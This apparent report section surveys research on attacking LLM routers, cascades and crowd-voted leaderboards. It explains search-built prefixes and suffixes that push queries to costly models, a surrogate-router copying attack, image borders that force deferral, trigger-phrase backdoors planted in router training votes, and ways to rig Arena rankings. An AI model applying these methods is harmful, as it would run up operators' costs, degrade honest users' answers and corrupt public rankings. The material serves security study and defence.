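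Suppose the strong model costs 20 units per query and the weak one costs 1. If a share p of queries reaches the strong model, the mean cost is

20p + 1 × (1 - p) = 1 + 19p

If half the queries go to the strong model, the mean cost is 10.5 units per query. An attack that redirects every query to the strong model raises the mean to 20, nearly double. The increase is proportionally larger for an operator who normally sends fewer queries to that model. If only a tenth go there, the mean cost is 2.9 units, and the same attack multiplies it by almost seven.

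### Four ways to score a query

Shafran and colleagues attacked four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source project whose developers included Chiang and Stoica of Arena. The routers all learnt from people's votes between pairs of answers but differ in how they turn those votes into a score.

- Similarity-weighted ranking converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with old queries on which people voted. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model in which votes on similar queries count for more. It needs no training beforehand, only the stored votes.
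- Matrix factorisation learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with the query's embedding to predict how well that model would do. The difference between the two predictions goes through the Bradley-Terry curve to give the strong model's chance of winning.
- The BERT classifier adapts BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict whether the strong model would win, lose or tie.
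- The fine-tuned language model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It predicts how good the weak model's answer would be on a scale from 1 to 5, and the router's score is the probability of a grade below 4.

All four routers are much cheaper to run than the strong model, because an expensive router would use up the savings. But this means that routing depends on a small model, which is easier to confuse than a large one.

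### A prefix that makes any query look hard

The attack searches for a short string to put in front of a query. The string starts as ten identical tokens. In each round, a program picks one of the ten positions at random, tries 32 random replacements there, and keeps whichever version the router scores highest. The search took 58 rounds on average and at most about half an hour on one graphics processor.

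The program runs this search on the prefix alone. The attacker then puts the same prefix in front of every query, without having to guess which ones would have gone to the weak model.

Shafran and colleagues set each router's threshold to send about half the queries to the strong model. They built ten prefixes per router and tested them on 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and 100 school maths problems from GSM8K. The upgrade rate is the share of queries originally routed to the weak model that went to the strong one when a prefix was added.

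| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

These are white-box results, and no query moved in the wrong direction.

The prefixes did not harm the answers. Some responses included a comment on the jumble of characters before the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the strong model and a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, accuracy on the maths problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, depending on the router. Scores on the other two sets hardly changed because the two models were about equally good at them. In a smaller test with a GPT-4 model from November 2023 as the strong model, maths accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%.

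Telling the router to treat the query as complex worked badly. The researchers tried four such instructions, two of their own and two written by language models. One got the BERT router to upgrade nearly every query to the strong model, but most did little, and some backfired. On the matrix-factorisation router, all four sent the weak model every maths problem that would otherwise have gone to the strong one. A language model used as a judge may obey an instruction hidden in an answer, because it has learnt to follow instructions. These routers, by contrast, only turn text into a score, and a claim that a question is hard need not resemble the hard questions they were trained on.

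Random text was often more effective than the instructions. Ten tokens chosen at random, with no search, upgraded between 6% and 97% of queries. The routers evidently tend to score strange text as difficult, and the search finds the text they score as most difficult.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, repeated the attack on the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model and upgraded 86–99% of the maths problems. The average score rose by 87 percentage points on the matrix-factorisation router but by only 1.6 points on the similarity-weighted router. The smaller rise still upgraded 90% of the problems, because that router's scores lie so close together that a small increase moves most of them over the threshold.

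The models in these tests are all old now, and the routers date from 2024. Replacing the models that answer the queries would not stop the attack, because it acts on the router. A newer router might resist the attack better, but these figures can't show whether it would.

### Attacking a router without seeing inside it

An outsider can't usually read a commercial router's scores, so Shafran and colleagues also built prefixes on one of the four routers and tested them on the other three. The average upgrade rate fell from 93.9% to 70.2%, and it varied between pairs of routers. On the multiple-choice questions, prefixes built on the matrix-factorisation router upgraded 82% of queries on the similarity-weighted router, while prefixes built on the BERT router upgraded only 16% on the matrix-factorisation router. Doubling the prefix to 20 tokens raised the average to 81.3%.

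They then tried 40 of these prefixes on three commercial routers in late 2024, using the MT-Bench questions.

| Service | Originally sent to the strong model | Effect of the prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | 79–91% of the rest upgraded; cost up 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | 82% | 15–21% of the rest upgraded |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 prefixes moved every query to GPT-4o, at over 8 times the cost; the others had no effect |

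NotDiamond resisted manipulation best, but it also saved the least money because it already sent most queries to the strong model. OpenRouter was affected most because it had been sending nearly all queries to a cheap model.

Another method adds readable text that makes a simple query resemble a hard one. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) collected queries that several routers had scored as hard, then had GPT-4o write a general-purpose opening that shared their common features. Adding this opening moved 69% of simple queries to a stronger model when the router was a fine-tuned language model, 37% when it used matrix factorisation and 30% when it used similarity-weighted ranking. They concluded that routers without trained parameters are the most robust.

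Later results don't support that conclusion. When Zhang and colleagues used the same method on maths problems, the order reversed, with 79% upgraded on similarity-weighted ranking and 41% on the fine-tuned language model. Shafran and colleagues' search also defeated the similarity-weighted router almost completely. The safest design seems to depend on the questions, the threshold and the attack.

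### Copying a hidden router

Both of these methods use routers the attacker already has. In *Route to Rome Attack*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead build a copy of the target router and attack the copy. Their method, R²A, only requires the service to reveal which model answered each query, as routing services often do for billing.

The attacker sends the target router 120 queries, records which model it picks for each, and trains a surrogate to make the same choices. The surrogate is a weighted mixture of several open-source routers and one new router, which is small because 120 examples would not be enough to train a large one. If the target resembles one of the open-source routers, training can give that router most of the weight; otherwise, the new router can learn the difference.

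The attacker can compute how each token affects the surrogate's choice and use this to search for a suffix, a string added to the end of the query. The search starts with one query and adds another each time the suffix works on all the earlier ones. It also rescales each router's contribution so that the router with the largest numbers doesn't dominate. Without rescaling, success on the matrix-factorisation router fell from 95% to 49%.

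On OpenRouter, the share of queries that reached a strong model rose from 27% to 74% on average over six question sets. The cost per million tokens rose 2.7 times on one set and 2.9 times on another. Collecting the 120 training examples cost $0.98.

The results behind that average vary widely. OpenRouter routed unmodified queries erratically, and on the maths problems it sent an average of 37% of them to a strong model over three runs, with a standard deviation of 53 percentage points. With R²A, the share on those problems was 88%, but adding a request to think step by step produced 85%. R²A had a much larger advantage over that request on multiple-choice questions, where 89% of queries reached a strong model, compared with 24% for the request. On a set of difficult chat prompts, R²A's share was only 4 points higher than that of the unmodified queries.

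It also made little difference to P2L, a router that Arena's founders helped develop. It raised the strong models' share from 67% to 74%, and the request to think step by step had the same effect. So the method works better on some routers than on others, even though its surrogate is meant to adapt to each.

Tang and colleagues also tested a suffix built for OpenRouter on ChatGPT's automatic mode for GPT-5, which switches between a fast model and a slower reasoning model but did not reveal which it used. They had a language model compare answers to 50 questions with and without the suffix. It chose the answers to the modified questions 64% of the time, and the wording of those answers was closer to the reasoning model's.

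This is weak evidence that the suffix changed the routing. Random choices would favour the modified queries at least that often about 3% of the time, and the judge may have preferred some answers just because they were longer. The suffix could also have changed the style of the answer without changing the model. In one example, the system reasoned for 51 seconds with the suffix and not at all without it. This is more direct evidence, but it is only one case.

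### Forcing a cascade to ask the expensive model

A cascade chooses between models later than an ordinary router does, after the weak model has answered. The system computes a confidence score from that answer. If the score is below a threshold γ, the system discards the answer and sends the query to the strong model, which operators call deferral.

This changes the cost calculation, because the operator pays for the weak model every time. If a share d of queries is deferred, the mean cost with the same prices is

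1 + 20d

If a cascade defers 30% of queries, the mean cost is 7 units per query. If an attacker gets every query deferred, the mean rises to 21 units, more than the 20 the operator would pay without a cascade.

To get a query sent to the strong model in a cascade, an attacker has to make the weak model's answer uncertain, and a misleading description of the question's difficulty is not enough to do that. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this to cascades that answer questions about images. Their attack shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a 16-pixel border of computed colours. The same border works on any picture, and the strong model can still answer correctly because the picture's contents stay visible.

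The attacker doesn't know how the cascade measures confidence. It might use the probability of the chosen answer, the perplexity of the whole reply, or the similarity of several replies to the same question. Liu and colleagues therefore target the weak model's next-token probabilities, which affect all three. They train the border to make those probabilities more even without changing how the tokens rank. With their usual setting, probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% would become about 59%, 28% and 13%.

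Keeping the order affects the cascade's accuracy. With the usual border, accuracy on one question set was 90%. With a border trained instead to make the model as uncertain as possible, it was 73%, slightly lower than without an attack.

The attack made cascades built from Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL models defer nearly every query, even where they normally deferred few. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the average probability that the small Gemma model assigned to its own answer fell from 87% to 4%. This table shows the Gemma cascade's accuracy at a threshold that would normally defer 10% of queries.

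| Question set | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% |
| MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% |
| ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% |

A border trained on MMBench also worked on the other two sets. To train it, the attacker needs the internal scores of the weak model or a related one. This is realistic because an operator who wants a cheap first model may well pick one that anyone can download. The tests used only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well the attack would work in a long conversation about a picture.

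### Poisoning the votes that train a router

An attacker can also act before the router is trained. RouteLLM's routers learnt partly from votes on Chatbot Arena, which is open to anyone. Lin and colleagues tested what would happen if someone used those votes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a query contains a certain phrase.

To plant a backdoor in a router, researchers took 10% of the simple queries in its training data, choosing those where the strong model had the least advantage. They added a meaningless trigger phrase to each query and relabeled it as needing the strong model. They also kept the original versions in the data, which helped the router learn that the phrase made the difference. A router trained on this data should behave normally until a query contains the phrase, then send that query to the strong model.

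The backdoor worked up to 97.93% of the time on the router built from a fine-tuned language model. The trigger phrase had almost no effect on routers trained on clean data, so the planted examples were responsible. The matrix-factorisation router was also vulnerable, but it still routed ordinary queries about as well as before, so testing it on those queries would not have revealed the backdoor. Similarity-weighted ranking, which has no trained parameters that could store a general rule about the phrase, was the least vulnerable, though an attacker can still add votes to the collection it uses.

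The researchers edited a data set instead of casting votes on the live site, which would be harder. If a collection had 55,000 votes and half of them were on simple queries, poisoning 10% of those would take about 2,750 votes. The attacker would also have to be shown a strong model against a weak one and tell which was which while their names were hidden. The operator might then remove the votes, or never train a router on them. But if the attack worked, the attacker could use the phrase for as long as the router stayed in service, with no further search.

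### What an attacker stands to gain

Getting better answers for free is the most plausible aim, because the attacker benefits directly and needs to control only their own queries. The attacker gains only if the strong model is clearly better at the task and the service charges the same whichever model it uses. A customer who pays OpenRouter for each model's tokens would only raise their own bill by adding a suffix. The likely victim is a company that builds an application on such a router and charges its users a fixed price.

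Honest users may also get worse answers. Suppose half of all queries normally reach the strong model, but attackers now send 20% of the queries and all of theirs reach it. The operator raises the threshold until the overall share is back to half, which returns its bill to normal. If the attackers' queries still pass, only 30 of every 80 honest queries now reach the strong model, or 37.5% instead of 50%.

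These attacks are less useful to someone who only wants to run up the operator's bill, because an attacker who doesn't care about the answers can send hard maths questions, which reach the strong model without a prefix. The effect also depends on volume. If 1% of existing traffic carries a prefix, the mean cost in the earlier example rises from 10.5 to about 10.6 units. An application with few users or a generous free tier is more vulnerable to a flood of queries than a large service is, but the flood would be expensive even without prefixes.

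Large operators still stand to lose a lot of money. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that routing in GPT-5 saves OpenAI about $1.86 billion a year. An attack that spread widely, perhaps through a browser extension that added a suffix to every query, could reduce such savings.

Attackers could also try to make answers worse by sending hard queries to the weak model. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the maths problems, where GPT-4o alone solved 58% and Mixtral 14%. They used the routers' scores to search for prefixes, as Shafran and colleagues did.

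| Router | Upgraded | Downgraded | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy after downgrading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% | 38.0% | 15.1% |
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% | 34.0% | 18.1% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 89.6% | 71.4% | 38.0% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 85.8% | 10.4% | 33.0% | 33.8% |

Downgrading was harder on all four routers, probably because odd text tends to look difficult. On the router built on a fine-tuned language model, prefixes designed to lower the score sometimes raised it. When Shafran and colleagues tried to send queries to the weak model, their prefixes downgraded at most 5% of the queries on that router and upgraded 21–55%.

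The matrix-factorisation router's accuracy, however, fell almost to that of the weak model alone. A user who received a wrong answer would have no obvious way to tell that the router had caused it. Misrouting may also send a query to a model with weaker safeguards than the one the operator intended.

Few people would want to downgrade their own queries, so the attacker has to change somebody else's. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker intercepts the query on its way to the service. Anyone who can do that could also rewrite the question or read the user's private messages, which would usually be worse than getting a cheaper model to answer. Shafran and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead trick users into sending the altered queries themselves. A popular prompt template with a prefix already in it would do this, and the people who copied it might only notice that the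 answers were poor.

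## How can votes, prompts and added models rig an arena?

Some people who vote on an arena may care more about the ranking than about the answers. The arena hides the names of the two models until after the vote, so a voter who wants to raise a favourite model must first work out which answer, if either, it wrote. The voter then picks that answer even if it is worse.

### Recognising an anonymous model

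The easiest way to identify a model is to ask which model it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven models, and each gave its own name or its developer's in more than 90% of replies. But the models often gave only a family name, such as Llama, and Arena discards votes from conversations that mention a model's name.

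The researchers, who included Arena's founders, therefore tried to recognise models by their wording. This is easier than identifying the author of an anonymous essay, because the visitor chooses the question. For a given prompt, they collected 50 answers from the target model and 50 from a mixture of other models, then trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Using only the length of the answer, the classifier was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using word counts, it was right 92–96% of the time for English prompts, and more than 95% of the time for most models with the best prompts, which were often maths problems, coding tasks or questions in other languages. Building the detector cost about $440.

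A detector with 95% accuracy in the test would be less useful on a live arena. Half the test answers came from the target, but on an arena with 190 models, the target appears in only about 1% of battles. In 1,000 battles, a detector with a 5% error rate would identify the target nine or ten times and falsely flag another model in nearly 100 other battles, since each battle has two answers to misjudge. Most of the attacker's votes would therefore go to the wrong model. These mistaken votes should largely cancel out because they are spread over many models, but they waste effort.

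Developers can identify their own models more easily. Huang, Nasr and colleagues point out that a developer could log everything its model writes for customers and look up each answer it sees on Arena. It could also train the model to leave a hidden watermark or to react to a secret prompt.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, used another method for models with downloadable weights. They ran several candidate models over an answer to see which was most likely to have written it. A quarter of the answers in each test came from the target model, and for most open models, more than 80% of the attributions to the target were correct. The first 30 tokens of an answer were often enough. For OpenAI's models, whose probabilities they could not read, they compared the answer with one fresh answer to the same prompt, and only 40–50% of their attributions were correct.

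The lower figure probably reflects less preparation. Fleisig and colleagues used prompts that real visitors had already sent, while Huang, Nasr and colleagues chose their prompts and collected many answers in advance, as a serious attacker would. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) shows that leaderboards for image generators have the same problem.

### Voting for the target

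To estimate how many votes an attacker needs, Huang, Nasr and colleagues simulated attacks on a copy of Arena's records, which held about 1.7 million votes. Their attacker voted only when the detector reported that the target model was in the battle. They assumed that the detector missed the target 5% of the time when it was present and falsely reported it 5% of the time when it was absent.

| Target | Change in rank | Votes | Prompts sent |
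|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd (an attack on a rival) | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, experimental version | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A few hundred to a few thousand votes were enough to rig the rankings, but the attacker had to send around 60 prompts for each vote. At one prompt a minute, day and night, 206,000 prompts would take 143 days. An attacker would need software or many helpers, so login checks and limits on each account make the attack much harder.

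An attacker's votes also move a model's rating more when the model has few votes already. Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. Another 100 wins would raise its win rate to 51.6% and its rating by about 11 points, enough to move it up several places near the top of Arena. If the model already had 50,000 votes, the same 100 wins would add only 0.7 points. New models therefore take fewer votes to promote, and the attacker wastes fewer prompts on them because arenas tend to show them more often.

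### Using the other 99% of battles

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can also use battles that don't involve the target model to improve its ranking. A classifier identifies both models in every battle. A program then works out which vote would most improve the target's rating relative to the model one place above it, and the attacker casts that vote.

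The simulations also used about 1.7 million past votes. In one, Phi-3-small, a Microsoft model, climbed 15 places over about 27,000 new votes, compared with one place without rigging. In a test on six models with 20,000 new votes each, the target model gained four places on average when the attacker voted only in its battles, and about ten when the attacker voted in every battle.

The researchers also simulated an arena that never showed the target model. The target still rose five or six places when the attacker rigged battles between other models.

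In these tests, the attacker knew every model's name. Min and colleagues then ran a more realistic simulation with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and a real classifier that identified the right model about 79% of the time. The target rose five places on average when the attacker had the full record of past votes, but only about three when the attacker saw just the public ratings. The second figure better reflects what an outsider could do, unless the site has published its votes.

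### How a vote between two models helps a third

Three models are enough to show why this works. Suppose each pair has met 100 times, with these results:

- A and B: 50 wins each
- A and C: 60 wins for A, 40 for C
- B and C: 60 wins for B, 40 for C

The Bradley-Terry model gives A and B equal ratings, about 70 points above C. Someone who wants A to win then adds 20 votes for C over B, so that B and C have 60 wins each against the other. When the site refits the ratings, A is 45.1 points above C and B is 20.5 above C. A now leads B by 24.6 points, although none of the new votes involved A.

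A still beats C, and C now ties with B, which suggests that A should beat B, but A and B tied in their direct comparisons. A single rating per model can't fit all three results, so the fitted ratings compromise by giving A a 53.5% chance of beating B.

The new votes barely change A's rating, which stays about 23 points above the average of the three models, but B's falls from 23 points above the average to about 1 point below it. The attacker gains by lowering the rival's rating, with votes that look like ordinary votes for an unrelated model.

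### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this ranking follows a known election rule, the Borda count. In an election with five candidates, each voter ranks all five and gives five points to the first, four to the second, and so on. Adding up the points puts the candidates in the same order as their average chance of beating another candidate. In the example, these averages are:

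| Model | Before the added votes | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | (50% + 60%) / 2 = 55% | 55% |
| B | (50% + 60%) / 2 = 55% | (50% + 50%) / 2 = 50% |
| C | (40% + 40%) / 2 = 40% | (40% + 50%) / 2 = 45% |

The two methods agree because the site's best-fitting strengths make each model's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. For A, the fitted strengths predict 53.5 wins against B and 56.5 against C, which add up to 110, the same total as its actual 50 and 60. If every pair has the same number of votes, a model with a higher strength has a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so its actual average is also higher.

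The proof assumes that the site draws all pairs equally often. Arena does not do this exactly, so on the real leaderboard the match is only approximate. (The B and C pair in the example has 120 votes instead of 100, and the order still agrees.)

The Borda count has well-known weaknesses. A voter who prefers A can help it by ranking its strongest rival last, however good that rival is. Supporters can also nominate extra candidates who beat the rival but lose to A. Fleisig and colleagues note that the political scientist Benjamin Reilly documented both tactics in Kiribati, which uses the Borda count in some elections. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who label answers for a reward model have the same reason to misreport what they prefer.

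### Testing the old election tricks on Arena's votes

Fleisig and colleagues tested whether these tactics work on language models. They started with more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models and tried to promote each model in turn by adding at most 10,000 votes or ten copies of a model.

| Attack | Largest gain | Models the attacker must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Voting, with a new calculation for each battle | 20 places | All |
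| Voting by a simple rule | 15 places | Only the target |
| Adding copies of another model | 15 places | None |
| Choosing prompts that suit the target | 15 places | None |
| Adding copies and choosing prompts | 45 places | None |

The first method resembles Min and colleagues'. For every new battle, a program refits the ratings to find which result would help the target more. It raised 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, but it is slow. The simple rule is to vote for the target if it appears, and otherwise for whichever answer seems worse. Votes for the worse answer mostly hurt strong models, just as the votes for C hurt B. This rule moved 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the slower method. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes.

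### Adding other models

The third attack needs no dishonest votes at all. It uses the fact that a model's rating depends on which opponents it meets. Suppose an arena has four models, and A and B have these win rates:

| | Against each other | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 70% | 50% | 55.0% |
| B | 55% | 60% | 70% | 61.7% |

B beats A directly and ranks above it. But A does better than B against C, so A's supporters enter three more copies of C. If each new copy performs exactly like the original, A's average rises to 62.5% and B's falls to 60.8%. A now ranks above B, although every vote is honest and neither model has changed.

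In the tests, adding ten copies of the model that helped the target most usually raised the target by one to seven places, though one target rose from 19th to 4th. The researchers duplicated the recorded battles along with the model, so any lucky results were counted again with each copy. On a live site, each copy would have to win its own battles, and the operator could refuse to list it. Hays and colleagues analysed another approach, in which a developer enters clones of its own model in the hope that one ranks higher by chance.

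Ordinary decisions about which models to list also shift the ranking. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or excluding one family of models, such as all the Claude models, moved some unrelated models by one to four places. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential model from a set of 64 and recalculated the ratings, 28 of the others changed places, one of them by ten. An arena can therefore reorder the other models unintentionally when it retires an old one.

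### Choosing prompts

A voter can also help a model by asking questions that suit it and then voting honestly. If a model is unusually good at Hungarian, someone who asks hundreds of questions in Hungarian will mostly vote for it, without having to recognise it.

Fleisig and colleagues looked for each model's best language and added copies of past battles in that language. Reka Core rose from 33rd to 18th place when Hungarian battles were added, and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 38th to 23rd with added Croatian battles. As few as 500 extra prompts changed some models' ranks.

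These language results may overstate the danger. A language needed only 20 recorded battles to qualify, and a model can do well in 20 battles by luck. Choosing a model's best language from about 40 favours such lucky results, and copying the battles then multiplies them. A model that did well in the recorded Croatian battles might not do as well on new Croatian questions. Fleisig and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this, because models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer battles.

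A second, more convincing version of the test grouped prompts by whether they called for creativity, specialist knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, and models still rose by up to 14 places. An operator would find an excess of creative prompts harder to notice than a sudden increase in Hungarian ones.

The 45-place gain from combining added copies with chosen prompts is an extreme case. Only nine models rose more than ten places under the combined attack, fewer than under voting alone.

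How far a model moved up the ranking depended largely on the ratings just above it. Voting and added copies worked best for models with many competitors less than 50 points ahead, because a small gain in rating moved them past several at once. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move by voting, partly because they had already taken part in many battles.

### From 100,000 votes to several million

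Fleisig and colleagues did not try these attacks on the live site, for ethical reasons, and their main voting results assume that the attacker can identify the models. Their data set is also smaller than Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, although it is closer in size to the leaderboards for coding and search.

When the attacks were repeated on data sets between a quarter and twice the original size, rigging the same share of votes gave about the same gain in rank. An arena with ten times as many votes would therefore take roughly ten times as many rigged votes for the same gain. If that held up to 5 million votes, a gain of two or three places would need up to 100,000 rigged votes instead of 2,000, and the largest gains would need about half a million.

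That is far beyond the range they tested, and they made the larger data sets by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 votes. It also describes an attack spread over the whole leaderboard. Someone promoting a new model that has 3,000 votes can still raise its rank with a few hundred direct votes, however many votes the older models have.

### A few chosen votes or many random ones

The audit by Oyarhoseini and colleagues, in which reversing three of 57,477 votes changed first place, seems to imply that rigging is far easier than this. The researchers found those votes with influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a result would change if one observation had more or less weight. For the Bradley-Terry model, a vote's pull on the ratings depends on how surprising it was:

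pull = result - predicted probability

A vote's pull is its result, 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, minus the predicted chance of a win. If a strong model has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a win has a pull of 0.1 and a loss has a pull of -0.9, which is nine times as strong. The program estimates how each vote's pull affects the rating gap between two models, including indirect effects through the other models. It then changes the most influential votes and refits the ratings to confirm that the order changed.

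Huang, Shen and colleagues had already used this approach to look for votes to delete in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). Deleting two votes from an Arena data set of the same size changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to delete five votes, perhaps because the two teams treated ties differently.

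Expert voters may make a ranking harder to change. On MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, Huang, Shen and colleagues had to delete 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. But MT-Bench compared only six models, so its leaders may have been further apart. An NBA ranking was almost as fragile as Arena's, since deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. Close competition at the top is enough to make a ranking depend on a few results, even when the winner of each game is clear.

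Two models with nearly equal ratings can swap places without either being clearly better. Oyarhoseini and colleagues therefore also set a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model's whole confidence interval had to end up above the higher-ranked model's. This took 13 times as many changes on average. On Arena, reversing one vote swapped the models in 22nd and 23rd place, while reversing 12, still only 0.02% of the votes, put the lower-ranked one clearly ahead.

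Random votes distort an arena's rankings far less than votes cast to manipulate them. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which replacing 10% of votes with coin tosses moved models by five places at most.

Coin tosses shrink every model's advantage by the same proportion. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 58% becomes

0.9 × 58% + 0.1 × 50% = 57.2%

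When honest votes vary by chance, the stronger model still wins more often, and the order changes only where models were already close. An attacker's votes, however, all push the ratings in the same direction. Confidence intervals show only how much a rating might vary depending on which honest voters happened to vote, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the votes are free of rigging.

A real voter also can't reverse or delete other people's votes, as the audit did, and can only add new ones. Nine added votes were enough to change first place, even when the higher-rated model won every added battle, but the program chose which models met. A visitor to Arena has to take whatever pair the site offers. With 64 models there are 2,016 possible pairs, so if the site drew them equally often, collecting nine votes on one particular pair would take about 18,000 battles.

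## How can developers gain rank by what they test, submit and train on?

A developer can gain rank without rigging votes by choosing which versions of a model to test, which to submit and what to train them on. Each choice can raise a model's score by more than its improvement justifies.

### The luckiest of 27 versions

If a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model on an arena, the versions' ratings will still differ a little, because different visitors vote on them and ask different questions. If these random errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 ratings is on average 2.0 standard errors too high. With 3,000 votes per version against opponents of equal strength, a standard error is about 6.3 points, so the top version looks almost 13 points better than it is.

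Real versions also differ in quality. If their true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 ratings is about 24 points above the average version. As in best-of-n sampling, only part of that lead is real. About 17 points come from greater true strength and the other 7 from luck.

If the arena then rates the chosen version only on new votes, the luck disappears and the 17 points remain. If it adds the new votes to the old ones, the luck fades. Thirteen points of luck from 3,000 votes would shrink to about 6 after another 3,000 votes, and to less than 1 after another 50,000.

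### Private tests on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Arena had let a few large developers pick their best version in this way. They combined records of about 2 million battles between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of those models unusually rarely.

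To find unreleased models, researchers collected about 5,800 battles from Arena's live site between January and March 2025. They counted 27 anonymous models from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate image leaderboard had another 16 from Meta. They found none from universities.

Singh and colleagues also pointed to how quickly first place changed hands. A Google model took the lead on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another Google model was in front a day later. They thought a developer was unlikely to respond this quickly unless it was testing several versions at once. Their inference is plausible, but the timing is only indirect evidence for it.

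The two sides disagree about whether this was favouritism. Singh and colleagues called the practice an undisclosed policy for preferred developers. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. LMArena said it had tested nine versions for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That count probably includes the versions Cohere submitted for the study.

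LMArena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer may test several versions. The earlier rules had therefore probably not made this clear, even if nobody was barred from doing so. LMArena pointed out that large companies would have more versions to test anyway.

### How many points private testing was worth

The most widely reported claim was that testing ten versions could add about 100 points. Singh and colleagues give that figure in a summary of their simulation, but in their fuller description, 20 versions added about 50 points. LMArena objected that neither number came from Arena's data. The researchers had drawn ratings from a bell curve whose width they chose, and that width determines the size of the gain. The simulation therefore shows that picking the best version raises the expected score, but not by how much on Arena.

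LMArena estimated that a developer gains about 11 points by testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes. This is plausible if the versions are equally good, since a simple calculation then gives about 14. LMArena added that the gain shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote, and that any larger gain must come from a better model. Hays and colleagues agree that private testing gives no advantage from luck if the public ranking uses only fresh votes.

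But 11 points can move a model up several places. ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a report on Arena's ranking for mid-October 2026, lists the second-placed model at 1507 points and the tenth at 1494. Another 11 points would have lifted the tenth model to third place, but not to first, which Google's Gemini 4 Argon held with 1525.

Under the old rules, Arena announced a model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A score published on launch day could therefore be based entirely on the votes that had led the developer to choose that version. Later votes would correct the score, but probably after most of the publicity.

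LMArena responded with a rule that if a developer tests more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score is marked "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes help, but if the site pools them with 2,000 test votes, half the boost from luck remains when the label is removed. A developer that tests exactly ten versions avoids the label, and the luckiest of ten equally good versions with 2,000 votes each would score about 12 points too high.

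In a small experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the live site twice without telling LMArena that the entries were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped.

Both sides are right about this result. With intervals that wide, two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap could easily be chance. But a developer that published only the better score would have gained four places. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Chance would seldom produce a 38-point gap, so Arena's voters probably preferred one version's answers.

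### Unequal access to data

Each battle also gives a developer a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% between them. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small company.

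LMArena did not deny that it showed some models more often. It said that it favoured the best models, whoever made them, to give visitors better answers. It disputed the claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put their share at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the smaller figure covers only fully open-source models. In the version of the study that puts their share at 8.9%, adding the other models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

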